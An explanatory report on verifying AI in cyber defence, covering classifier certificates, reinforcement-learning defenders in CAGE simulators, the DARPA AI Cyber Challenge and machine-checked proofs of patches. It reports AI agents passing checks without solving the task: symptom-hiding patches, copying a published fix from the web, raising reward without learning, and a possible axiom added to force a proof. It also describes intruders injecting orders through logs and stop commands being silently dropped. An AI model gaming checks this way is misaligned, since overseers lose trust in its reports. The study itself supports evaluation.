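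The large open language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times as many as VGGNet-16. Verification of text systems has so far mostly covered small parts of them. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels the list. The proofs cover only the classifier, and only for lists inside a box drawn around the known rephrasings of a sentence. They don't apply to a new rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the box. Even within these limits, 662 of the 1,080 properties were false.

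*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes certified bounds on how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for a few text samples and small changes to them. This is an advance in scale, but it is still some way from a guarantee about the model's output, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

Text also lacks a natural notion of a small change, because swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while rewriting every word can preserve it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers checking all possible texts up to a certain length instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box would have to try them all in the worst case. The paper also argues against limiting how much the whole model's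 output can change in response to any change in its input, because such limits become more pessimistic with each layer and weaken the sharply focused attention that a model needs for step-by-step tasks. It recommends restricting the inputs to formally structured sets, such as those a grammar describes. Some machine-written logs might fit that description, but an attacker's email would not.

### When the property holds and the verdict is wrong

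*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that of the techniques it covers, only neural network verification gives a certificate, rather than a test score, on whether any input in a declared set can change a component's output. Such a certificate does not show that a classifier is accurate. A classifier that gives every input the same low score, and so calls everything harmless, satisfies all five of Chen and colleagues' properties, because its score never changes and it never makes a high-confidence accusation that an attacker could overturn. Only measuring its accuracy on real examples would reveal the problem, and all the difficulties with measuring error rates described earlier would apply.

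Their actual spam-account detector is far better than that, but it still misses 18.4% of the spam accounts in its test set. The proofs don't rule out these misses, and they don't rule out false alarms either. For example, a video editor that runs in the browser may have good reasons to use WebAssembly and many web workers. Monotonicity guarantees that starting another worker will never lower the editor's score, but it doesn't prevent the detector from blocking the editor.

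If a detector mistakes a malicious file for a harmless one, a proof of local robustness at that file establishes that the detector will make the same mistake for every nearby variant. This is why researchers usually report certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the predicted label is both stable and correct. Calculating it requires knowing the correct label, which may not be known for a new file.

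This matters most for new kinds of attack. The near-perfect certificates for tree-based intrusion detectors apply to boxes around attack flows that researchers had already recorded and labelled. When the same experiment blended flows from different attack families, detection fell to 94.8% for the random forest and 93.4% for XGBoost. An attack that resembles none of the recorded families may start outside every box, so the certificates may not cover it.

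## Defenders trained by trial and error in simulated networks

A classifier labels a file or a connection but doesn't decide how to respond. Many organisations make that decision with playbooks, fixed procedures that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known pattern appears. Over the past five years, researchers have tried to train software, mostly by reinforcement learning, to choose the response itself.

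In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and repeats this until the episode ends. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward. An agent defending a network typically observes alerts and which machines are running, and has to infer whether a machine is compromised. Its actions usually include monitoring the network, setting up a decoy, isolating a machine and restoring one to a clean state.

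An untrained agent acts almost at random, and common training methods need millions of interactions, according to *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026). On a working network, many of the early interactions would disconnect people for no reason, so most developers train their defenders in simulators.

### CAGE Challenge 2

The most widely used simulator is CybORG. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions run by a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, which opened in April 2022.

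The defender protects a factory network with three parts: user machines, supporting servers, and an operational section whose main server keeps the factory running. The intruder starts with full control of one user machine and can never be evicted from it. At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can scan the whole network, analyse one machine, or place a decoy service on it. "Remove" ejects an intruder who does not yet have full control of a machine, and "Restore" works even against one who does. The reward at each step is

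R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i,

where h and s are the numbers of ordinary machines and servers under the intruder's full control, r is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and i is 1 if the intruder disrupts the operational server. The best possible total is zero.

This reward formula is the closest thing the defender has to a specification, and someone should validate it. The penalty for restoring a machine equals the penalty for leaving an ordinary machine under the intruder's control for ten steps. So with five steps left, a defender that maximises reward will leave the intruder alone if the intruder can't reach a server.

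The organisers ran each entry 1,000 times against each of three attackers, for 30, 50 and 100 steps. B-line uses knowledge of the network to go directly to the operational server. Meander takes over every machine it finds in one part of the network before moving to the next. The third attacker does nothing, and almost every entry scored zero against it, the best possible score. The scores below are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals, and the total covers both active attackers at all three lengths.

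| Defender | B-line, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, with some fixed rules (first place) | −13.8 | −16.6 | −54.6 |
| Ensemble of ensembles | −11.4 | −19.4 | −56.9 |
| Single policy | −17.2 | −22.9 | −74.0 |
| Ensemble trained with another algorithm | −24.0 | −67.9 | −145.7 |

*Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), a review of the field, reports that a team from Cardiff University won the competition. The team used hierarchical proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO improves a policy in small steps, and in a hierarchical version a selector identifies the attacker and hands control to a policy trained against it. The winning defender mostly analysed machines and removed the intruder early, while the runner-up relied on decoys.

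A selector of this kind has an easy task when there are only two active attackers and it was trained against both. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) points out that the evaluation also left out the simulated staff whose ordinary work causes false alerts. This made the test easier than a real network, and the scores don't measure how a defender copes with such alerts. *CybORG++* (2024) reports bugs in the simulator: several of the defender's actions did not work as intended, only certain kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty, and some break-ins never showed up in the defender's observations.

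### What a score measures

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the 2024 round, is more realistic. Five defenders guard different parts of a military network. Every machine has a simulated user who sometimes sets off a false alert, and the defenders lose points when users can't work. Actions also take time. For example, restoring a machine occupies a defender for five steps.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited this benchmark by rerunning the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison. They reproduced both published scores closely: −191.34 against −193.68 for KEEP, and −131.34 against −129.53 for H-MARL Expert. The scores are harder to interpret, because the simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions. That penalty accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's losses and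 for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between the two defenders, so most of H-MARL's lead comes from ordering fewer restorations. The top two entries on the official leaderboard were 4.65 points apart, which is less than the standard error of a single 100-episode run of KEEP (about 6.3).

The choice of attacker affects the score far more. When Rice and colleagues changed the scripted attacker so that it gained control faster and spent more of its time disrupting services, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. A defender's score therefore measures its performance against one script, which a real intruder won't follow.

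### What the 2023 study found missing

Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute, found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use. From 23 interviews in the UK, the US and Australia, they drew up six requirements for a trustworthy one:

- adaptability to new threats
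- transferability to networks that differ from the training environment
- security against theft and tampering
- observability, so that operators can follow what is happening
- auditability, through logs of decisions and the reasons for them
- directability, so that operators can redirect or stop the system

They also asked policymakers to set thresholds for authorising agents, similar to the levels of autonomy for vehicles. An agent would need a certain level of capability and trustworthiness before it could take decisions of a given risk, and the threshold might change with the threat. They left the values to future guidance. CAGE scores would be a poor basis for these values, because KEEP would pass a threshold of −200 against one attacker and fail it against another.

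Directability also needs testing. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple supervisor program that ordered defenders to restore machines that an intruder held. CAGE 4 discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy with its last action, without giving an error message. Against the harsher attacker, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to KEEP and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL took effect. When the supervisor waited for each defender to become idle, about 99% of its orders took effect. A human supervisor's stop command could also be discarded without the supervisor knowing.

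### The UK's research programme

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) worked on these problems for four years, until March 2025, with funding from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The consultancy Frazer-Nash led the work on defensive concepts. Its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, written in the programme's final months, reports more than 100 tasks and over £20 million of research.

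Some of that work moved beyond simulators. Two contractors worked with Dstl to deploy a team of trained defenders on a stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's platform management system. Another project put a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone system. The first field trials showed that the agent could be integrated, which is a weaker result than showing that it can stop an attack. The defence company QinetiQ independently evaluated agents that had trained in a simulator called PrimAITE and then moved to a virtual network.

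In one smaller project, agents earned a higher average reward as training went on, although they were not learning to complete their task. In another, people shown numerical explanations of a defender's choices had trouble interpreting the negative scores.

ARCD also tried to rely less on scripted attackers. A poster by Frazer-Nash (2024) defines a defender's "exploitability" as how much an attacker gains by switching from its current tactics to the most damaging ones a search can find. Training against such attackers lowered this figure in CAGE 2 from 39.52 to −12.50, meaning the search no longer found a better attack. That is much stronger evidence than a score against B-line, but a more thorough search might still find one, as happened with the neural networks that Chen and colleagues trained against simulated attacks.

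### From the simulator to a network

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulator and live network into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network and the real one. The second comes from how developers model the task, and would remain even if the simulator copied the network perfectly. For instance, if developers leave ordinary users out of the simulation, a defender may learn to stop attacks by cutting off everyone's traffic.

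In an early transfer test cited by Du and Kiekintveld, policies trained in CybORG succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator, a network of virtual machines running real software. In the most informative recent test, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained agents in a simulator, then placed them in a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated staff, where an automated attacker worked for two hours. The agents could power a machine off or block its traffic. One agent kept the attacker from its goal and consistently received a lower combined penalty for attack and disruption than a hand-written policy. The hand-written policy also blocked the attacker, but it acted on every alert and took far too much offline. Five people with experience of reading logs received the lowest penalties of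 all because they were better at recognising false alarms.

That result is a success for transfer, though only on one network and against one attack tool. The agents could also handle added or removed machines without retraining, which most earlier designs could not.

Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender directly on eight virtual machines instead of in a separate simulator. To save time, the defender learned its own model of the network and practised inside that model. After three days on a single graphics processor, its losses were about half those of two standard methods. But the two attackers followed fixed scripts, the users were programs, and eight machines is very small for a company network. In November 2026, Rice and colleagues wrote that they knew of no defender in production that used reinforcement learning to choose its responses.

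### Language models in the same role

A language model already has general knowledge of computers and attacks, so it doesn't have to learn each network from scratch. *COHORT* (2026) presents such models as an answer to reinforcement learning policies that nobody can read and that transfer badly. Language models are slower, however. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a small security model took about 3.7 seconds per answer, while a PPO agent took milliseconds. That delay would hardly have mattered at QNET, where Defender took 102 seconds to decide, but a million practice steps at 3.7 seconds each would take about six weeks. The study used the language model to guide a PPO agent early in its training on CAGE 2. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) trains small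 agents to copy a language model's defensive choices on simulated networks of 4 to 12 machines.

An explanation in fluent English is easier to read than a neural network's weights, but it can still be wrong. Language models also add a weakness. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models process commands and data as one stream of text. An intruder who can write to a log that the defender reads can therefore try to give the defender orders.

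### Filtering actions with a shield

An agent can earn a good average reward and still occasionally cause a disaster. In one experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crossing a slippery grid learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. A shield is a separate program that allows an agent's action only if, according to a model of the network, every possible result leaves the network in a state from which it can be kept safe.

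The algorithm for computing that set starts with all the states that meet the specification. It removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the current set, and repeats until no more states drop out. Every state in the remaining set, W, has at least one action whose possible results all lie in W. The shield allows only such actions, so a network that starts in W stays in W. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) sets this up as a game between the agent and its environment. The argument holds for any policy, including a language model or a huge neural network, without computing bounds on the policy's layers.

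Suppose a network has three machines. A and B each run the login service that all staff need, and C stores files. The specification is that at least one of A and B is always connected. The agent can isolate a machine, reconnect one or wait. Of the 2³ = 8 combinations of connected machines, six meet the specification. Waiting changes nothing in this model, so the agent can remain in any of these six states, and W contains them all.

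| Connected machines | Machines the agent may isolate |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B or C |
| A, B | A or B |
| A, C | C |
| B, C | C |
| A | None |
| B | None |

The rule has a drawback, because an intruder on the last login server stays connected. The drawback is greater in a more cautious model, where one login server may crash permanently at any moment. The state in which only A is connected still meets the specification, but W no longer includes it because A could crash. Until a crash has happened, W contains only states with both A and B connected, so the agent may not isolate either server, even if it is infected.

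Suppose that in the first model's network, B's login service reads its passwords from C, while A keeps its own copy. Nobody recorded this dependency, so the model omits it. The agent detects malware on A and isolates it, which the shield allows because B is still connected. The agent then detects malware on C and isolates that too, which the shield allows because C does not run the login service. B is still connected, but nobody can log in. The proof is correct for the model, but the model is wrong about one of the eight states, the one with only B connected. If the model had included the dependency, that state would not be in W, and the shield would have blocked the agent from isolating C.

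Du and Kiekintveld list service dependencies, authentication delays and actions that partly fail among the things that simulators leave out. A failed action can also defeat a shield. If the agent orders B to reconnect and the network drops the order, as CAGE 4 does, a shield that records B as connected anyway will then let the agent isolate A.

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) applies a related idea to network defence by putting a constraint solver inside the agent's decision loop. The solver checks safety requirements and steers learning towards safe actions. The number of possible network states makes any such method difficult to apply. Each of the 37 machines in Nyberg and colleagues' network can be connected or isolated, which gives about 137 billion combinations, even without counting where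 the intruder might be. Software can enforce a rule about the last login server by counting servers, but a more complex specification needs a simpler model of the network, which makes it easier to leave something out.

### Whether the gaps reinforce one another

Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute argue in the *Cyber Defense Review* that better engineering alone will not get such agents deployed. They describe a "control deficit" in which each problem perpetuates the others. Operators can't trust an agent whose decisions they can't interpret and whose failures they can't predict. Organisations therefore delay deployment, which leaves policymakers without the experience they need to write sensible rules. Without those rules, the technology is open to misuse, and attackers who adopt it put defenders under pressure to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the original faults.

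This argument rests on expert judgement. The four researchers developed it in weekly meetings over three months and did not measure any of the links. The first link is the most convincing, because a CAGE score reveals so little about failures. The link from deployment to rules looks weaker. Organisations already let playbooks and products such as Defender isolate machines without approval, and policymakers could use the operational experience recorded from those actions now. The thresholds that Lohn and colleagues proposed would also allow a gradual start. An organisation could authorise a shielded agent to isolate only ordinary laptops, compare its decisions with those of its analysts for some months, and then decide whether to let it isolate servers too.

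## Checking software patches written by AI: the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

A repaired program is easier to check than a decision to isolate a laptop, so patching is one of the more promising security tasks to automate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. In the final, the systems repaired most of the flaws they found, but some of their patches were wrong even though they stopped the crash and passed the tests.

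### The 2025 final

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The fullest account of the contest is a 2026 paper by Zhang, Park and colleagues, also titled *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") but separate from the survey of fact-checking methods mentioned earlier. Several of its authors competed and others organised the contest, so they had excellent data but also an interest in how the contest was portrayed.

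The seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 tasks built from real C and Java software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, gives the time limits as 12 hours for a task covering a whole program and six for one covering only a recent change. To show that it had found a flaw, a system submitted an input that triggered it, usually by crashing the program. It could also submit a patch, judge whether another tool's warning was correct, and link findings that belonged together.

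The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, modelled on old bugs, so that a language model could not recall a published fix. Because the programs were real, they also contained flaws nobody had planted, and the systems could score for those too.

The table combines figures from DARPA (2024), DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and slides by the programme manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

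| | 2024 semifinal | 2025 final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to submit a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's announcement describes the 68% patch rate in the final as a share of the flaws identified, but the 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. Older coverage gives lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63.

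Part of the improvement since 2024 came from changes in the competition rather than better systems. The semifinal used five programs, and the final used many more, with different flaws. In the semifinal, teams also had to trigger a flaw themselves before they could score for repairing it, which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than finding them. The totals combine the work of all seven teams. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 31 accepted patches, 27 of them for planted flaws.

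By DARPA's count, teams also patched 11 of the 18 real flaws. Zhang and colleagues, using the competition database, counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches. One of Team Atlanta's patches, for the document library PDFBox, matched the fix that the library's developers adopted, except for a blank line.

### How a patch earned points

Under the AIxCC (2025) scoring guide, a patch was worth six points at the start of a task, falling steadily to three at the deadline. An input that triggered a flaw was worth two points, falling to one. To score, a patch had to apply cleanly, build, fix at least one known flaw and pass the functionality tests without altering them. The guide also banned patches that merely hide a flaw. Its example is a program that releases the same memory twice, which a patch could appear to fix by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

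The organisers ran patches against all the teams' triggering inputs. One team's input could therefore defeat another team's patch, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) pointed out. After the round, people reviewed the patches by hand.

Wrong submissions cost points through an accuracy multiplier. The organisers multiplied a team's points on each task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of the team's submissions on that task that were accurate. At r = 0.9 the loss is 0.01%, and at r = 0.5 it is still only about 6%.

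This rule is lenient. Suppose a system has one patch that is certainly right, worth six points, and is considering a doubtful patch for a second flaw. If the second patch is right, the total is 12. If it is wrong, r falls to 0.5 and the total is 6 × 0.9375, or about 5.6. Submitting the doubtful patch therefore raises the expected total if it has more than a 6% chance of being right. This calculation ignores the points for linking findings, where a wrong patch could lose more. Such a low threshold makes sense in a contest meant to encourage attempts, but no maintainer would merge patches with those odds. Theori, a team that submitted aggressively, had a patch accuracy of only 31.7%. It lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third, 8.7 points behind second place.

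A team's score is an even weaker measure of the quality of its patches because several systems broke down during the round. Wireshark's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped two of the leading systems.

### What each check misses

An AI-written patch typically faces up to five checks, each with a different oracle.

Building the program shows that the changed code is still valid in its programming language. However, the program will usually still build if a patch deletes the whole faulty feature, including functions that users need.

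The evaluator then reruns the triggering input, normally with a sanitizer switched on. A sanitizer is extra code that halts a program when it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its own memory. The result depends on which sanitizer the evaluator uses and how many times they run the input. One planted flaw, in a video decoder, needed a different sanitizer from the usual one. Another crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran the input once discarded a real flaw.

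More seriously, a patch can remove the symptom and leave the cause. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, gives the example of a flaw in a parsing library that made the program stop with an error. The patch caught the error and returned an empty result without fixing the flaw. *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do security work, would accept such a patch because its last check is to rerun the original input.

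Existing tests catch patches that break something the developers thought to test, so how much they catch depends on who wrote them and for what purpose. The organisers had prepared functionality tests for the planted flaws. Of Team Atlanta's 28 patches for those flaws that passed the automatic checks, one was wrong. The unplanted flaws had no such tests, and 10 of the 14 patches for them were wrong. The *PatchIsland* paper attributes the difference to the tests, which is plausible, but the numbers are small and the unplanted flaws may also have been harder to repair.

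Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing a patched program can reveal another route to the same flaw or a new flaw that the patch introduced. It misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash, and it can miss crashes too. Zhang and colleagues spent 8,906 processor-hours fuzzing the unpatched programs. They found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have stricter formats and many of the flaws cause a program to hang. Since fuzzing missed so many known flaws, finding nothing after a patch is weak evidence that the patch works, particularly in Java.

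Two of the seven teams fuzzed their patches before submitting them. One, Shellphish, submitted only accurate patches, but the other's accuracy was 23.3%, largely because of bursts of invalid submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish also filtered its patches strictly and may have had easier flaws to repair, so its accuracy can't be credited to fuzzing alone.

A human reviewer can check whether the patch repairs the cause of the flaw and whether the program still does its job, so review can catch mistakes that cause no crash and that no test covers. But review is slow. When Zhang and colleagues tested two patching tools on the planted flaws, reviewing the output took one person-week per tool. Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge a patch. Correctly repairing one Wireshark flaw required knowing how a protocol for industrial cameras lays out its memory addresses, and a reviewer who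 didn't know this could approve a bad patch. Three of the teams used language models as additional judges, which is faster, but these models may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the patch.

### Three patches for one buffer

Take a parser, written in C, that reads a number n from a message and then copies n bytes into a buffer with room for 64. The format allows messages of up to 64 bytes. Somebody discovers that a message with n = 100 makes the parser write past the end of the buffer and crash. Three systems each add one line before the copy:

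- Patch A: `if (n < 0 || n > 64) return ERROR;`
- Patch B: `if (n < 0 || n > 32) return ERROR;`
- Patch C: `if (n > 64) return ERROR;`

Patch A is correct. Patch B closes the hole but also refuses legitimate messages of 33 to 64 bytes. The project's tests don't reveal this because their longest message is 32 bytes. Patch C fails when n, a signed number, is negative, even though the patch looks like the natural repair. If n is −1, it is not above 64, so the parser goes on to the copy. The C language's copying function expects an unsigned length and, on a typical modern computer, reads −1 as 2⁶⁴ − 1, about 18 billion billion bytes.

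| Check | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code builds | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The message with n = 100 no longer crashes it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Existing tests, up to 32 bytes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fuzzing | Pass | Pass | Fail, once n is negative |
| Review by someone who knows the format | Pass | Fail | Fail, if the reviewer notices the sign |
| A new test with a 48-byte message | Pass | Fail | Pass |

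Fuzzing should catch the flaw in patch C quickly. If the fuzzer fills the four bytes of n at random, half of all values are negative, and the chance that ten messages all miss the flaw is about one in a thousand. Fuzzing would take far longer if the program verified a checksum first, because the program would discard nearly every random message before parsing it.

Ordinary fuzzing cannot catch patch B, because refusing a message is not a crash. One remedy is to fuzz the old and new versions side by side and report any message that the old version handled without trouble but the new one treats differently. A 48-byte message would then expose patch B.

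Real patches fail in the same way. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP, a language for websites, whose `range()` function crashed when it received a number and an empty list. One repair makes the function reject any pair of arguments that are not both text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also stops programmers from combining a number with a digit written as text, which PHP deliberately allows. PHP's developers had added a test for this case along with their own fix.

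### How many accepted patches are wrong

Le and colleagues used that kind of test as a stricter check on patches. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. The developers had added a test when they fixed each bug. The AI system had no access to that test, and the researchers ran it only after the system had finished its patch.

Zhang and colleagues used human reviewers instead. They gave the 63 planted flaws, and the inputs that trigger them, to Claude Code and to MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system. Two experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check. The next table shows these results alongside *PatchIsland*'s count for the final.

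| Source of the patches | Passed the weaker checks | Wrong under the stricter check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, planted flaws | 53 | 20 | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval, planted flaws | 57 | 26 | 46% |
| Team Atlanta in the final | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, past bugs | 87 | 38 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, past bugs | 95 | 41 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, past bugs | 101 | 33 | 33% |

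In the last three rows, the weaker check confirms only that the triggering input no longer crashes the program. Adding the existing tests to it would have changed little, because Opus 4.7's patches failed those tests in only six of the 112 cases.

Zhang and colleagues give a lower rate of wrong patches for Team Atlanta, about 16%, and 21% for Trail of Bits, which came second. The two papers evidently count submissions differently, but by either count Team Atlanta's patches were wrong less often than those of the two simple agents. The more accurate competition systems generally tested a patch against several inputs that triggered the bug, fuzzed the patched program or had a model criticise the patch.

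The reviewers' examples show how these errors get through. One patch to an image library left wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another stopped an archive program from following dangerous links but also rewrote harmless ones. Several patches for endless loops capped the number of repetitions instead of repairing the loop. One introduced a memory leak. In most of these cases the program still runs, so a team that relied on automatic checks would release the patch and learn of the mistake from its users.

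The rates from Le and colleagues may somewhat overstate how often patches are wrong, because a developer's test reflects one project's design choices and a reasonable patch could fail it by making different ones. They could also understate it, since a patch may pass the test and be wrong elsewhere. The study's cases come from projects careful enough to add a test with each fix, which is not typical of software in general.

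Le and colleagues also found ways for a system to pass without solving the problem. In one trial run, the agent searched the web for the bug and copied the published fix. In another, it found the answer in the project's history. They blocked both methods in their standard set-up, but most of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed have at least one comparable weakness.

Newer models perform better. The share of all cases that passed the developers' tests rose from 43.8% with Sonnet 4.0 to 60.7% with Opus 4.7. The share that stopped the crash reached 90.2%, which leaves little room to use that measure to distinguish good systems from better ones.

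Patches for software built around language models seem even harder to get right. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that on average 72.3% of generated patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests. Many of them filtered out particular keywords in the model's output, which left the software open to other forms of the same attack.

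At these rates, an organisation that let AI patch its software unsupervised would install a bad patch quite often, and a hurried patch can cause an outage. The existing oracles are still useful for rejecting patches, but an organisation would want a check that covers every input before accepting one automatically.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

A proof can do that for any property that someone can state precisely. An engineer first writes a specification in the language of a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq that represents programs and mathematical statements in the same formal language. For the parser, two clauses would go a long way:

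1. For every message, the parser writes only to the 64 bytes of the buffer.
2. For every message with n from 0 to 64, the parser accepts the message and copies its n bytes correctly.

The prover, a person or a language model, then writes an argument that the patched code satisfies them. For patch A and the first clause, the argument has two cases. If n is below 0 or above 64, the parser returns before the copy and writes nothing. Otherwise, n is between 0 and 64, and the copy fills positions 0 to n − 1, which are all inside the buffer. In a proof assistant, each step becomes a formal object, including the arithmetic.

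A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of logical rules. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a language model can make thousands of failed attempts without doing any harm. People need to trust only the kernel, which is short enough for experts to study and for others to rewrite independently. Ladner and colleagues want the same arrangement for neural-network verifiers.

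No one can prove the first clause for patch C, because it is false when n is −1. Patch B satisfies the first clause but not the second, which fails at n = 48. If the engineer had written only the first clause, as someone worried about memory errors might, patch B would have a valid proof, and so would a parser that rejected every message. Omitting the second clause leaves the same gap as omitting the 48-byte test, and the kernel can't detect it. Somebody still has to validate the specification, though reading two clauses is much less work than reading every patch.

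The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that translates the proved code into machine instructions, the libraries the code calls, or the operating system and processor it runs on. A fault in any of these can break a property that the proof established. Proof assistants let users add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. A reviewer should therefore check the list of axioms, especially if a language model wrote the proof, since it could have added an axiom just to make the proof succeed.

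In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described a version of the widely used compression library zlib that Anthropic's Claude had written in Lean with little human guidance. The main theorem states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original data. This guarantee is valuable, but it would also hold for a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged. The programmer Kiran Gopinathan later fuzzed the library and found no memory errors in the proved code. However, the fuzzing found a way to crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

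### The case for wider use

Until recently, the main objection to such proofs was the amount of work they required. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers finished the first proof in 2009, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long. The programs in the AIxCC final had 54 million lines. Language models could weaken this objection because they can write long proofs with little human effort, and the proof checker's kernel rejects any invalid steps.

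The volume of AI-written code makes the question more pressing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank work that would improve AI security. Research on generating more secure code came fifth in importance, and formal verification of security properties ninth. They warn that AI-generated code can spread vulnerable software faster and on a larger scale, and they want AI used to write secure code and audit existing systems.

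The ranking reflects expert opinion, not measured benefit. The verification item is mainly about preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, such as copying data out of an organisation, and only indirectly about patches. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on verification could enlarge that company's market.

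Old programs such as curl and Wireshark are hard to verify because nobody has written a full specification of what they should do. A language model asked to infer one from the code may write the bugs into it. Checking a patch avoids part of this problem because the old program can serve as most of the specification. An engineer could require that the new version never writes outside its buffers, and that it behaves exactly like the old version on every input that did not trigger the flaw. Patch B would fail the second requirement and patch C the first. Proving both is still hard for a large C program, and the second is too strict for a repair that needs to change the program's behaviour more widely. For a one-line check on the length of a message, the two requirements are close to what a careful reviewer would want to know.

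## Proving a firewall or access change safe before it is applied

A rule that blocks traffic or removes someone's access is far shorter than most programs and usually contains no loops. Software can translate such a rule into a logical formula and check it against every possible packet or request before anyone applies it. The check covers only the proposed change, so it works equally well whether an engineer, a script or a language model proposed it, and nobody has to verify the model. Amazon has checked access policies in its cloud this way since at least 2018, and many large companies check router and firewall settings with a tool called Batfish.

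### From rules to formulas

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, an access policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain users certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions such as the address a request comes from. AWS grants a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. In 2018 Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, AWS's tool for analysing these policies. It encodes a policy as

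(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each A stands for an allow statement and each D for a deny statement, and each is itself a formula about the user, the action and the resource. The whole formula is true for exactly those requests that the policy grants.

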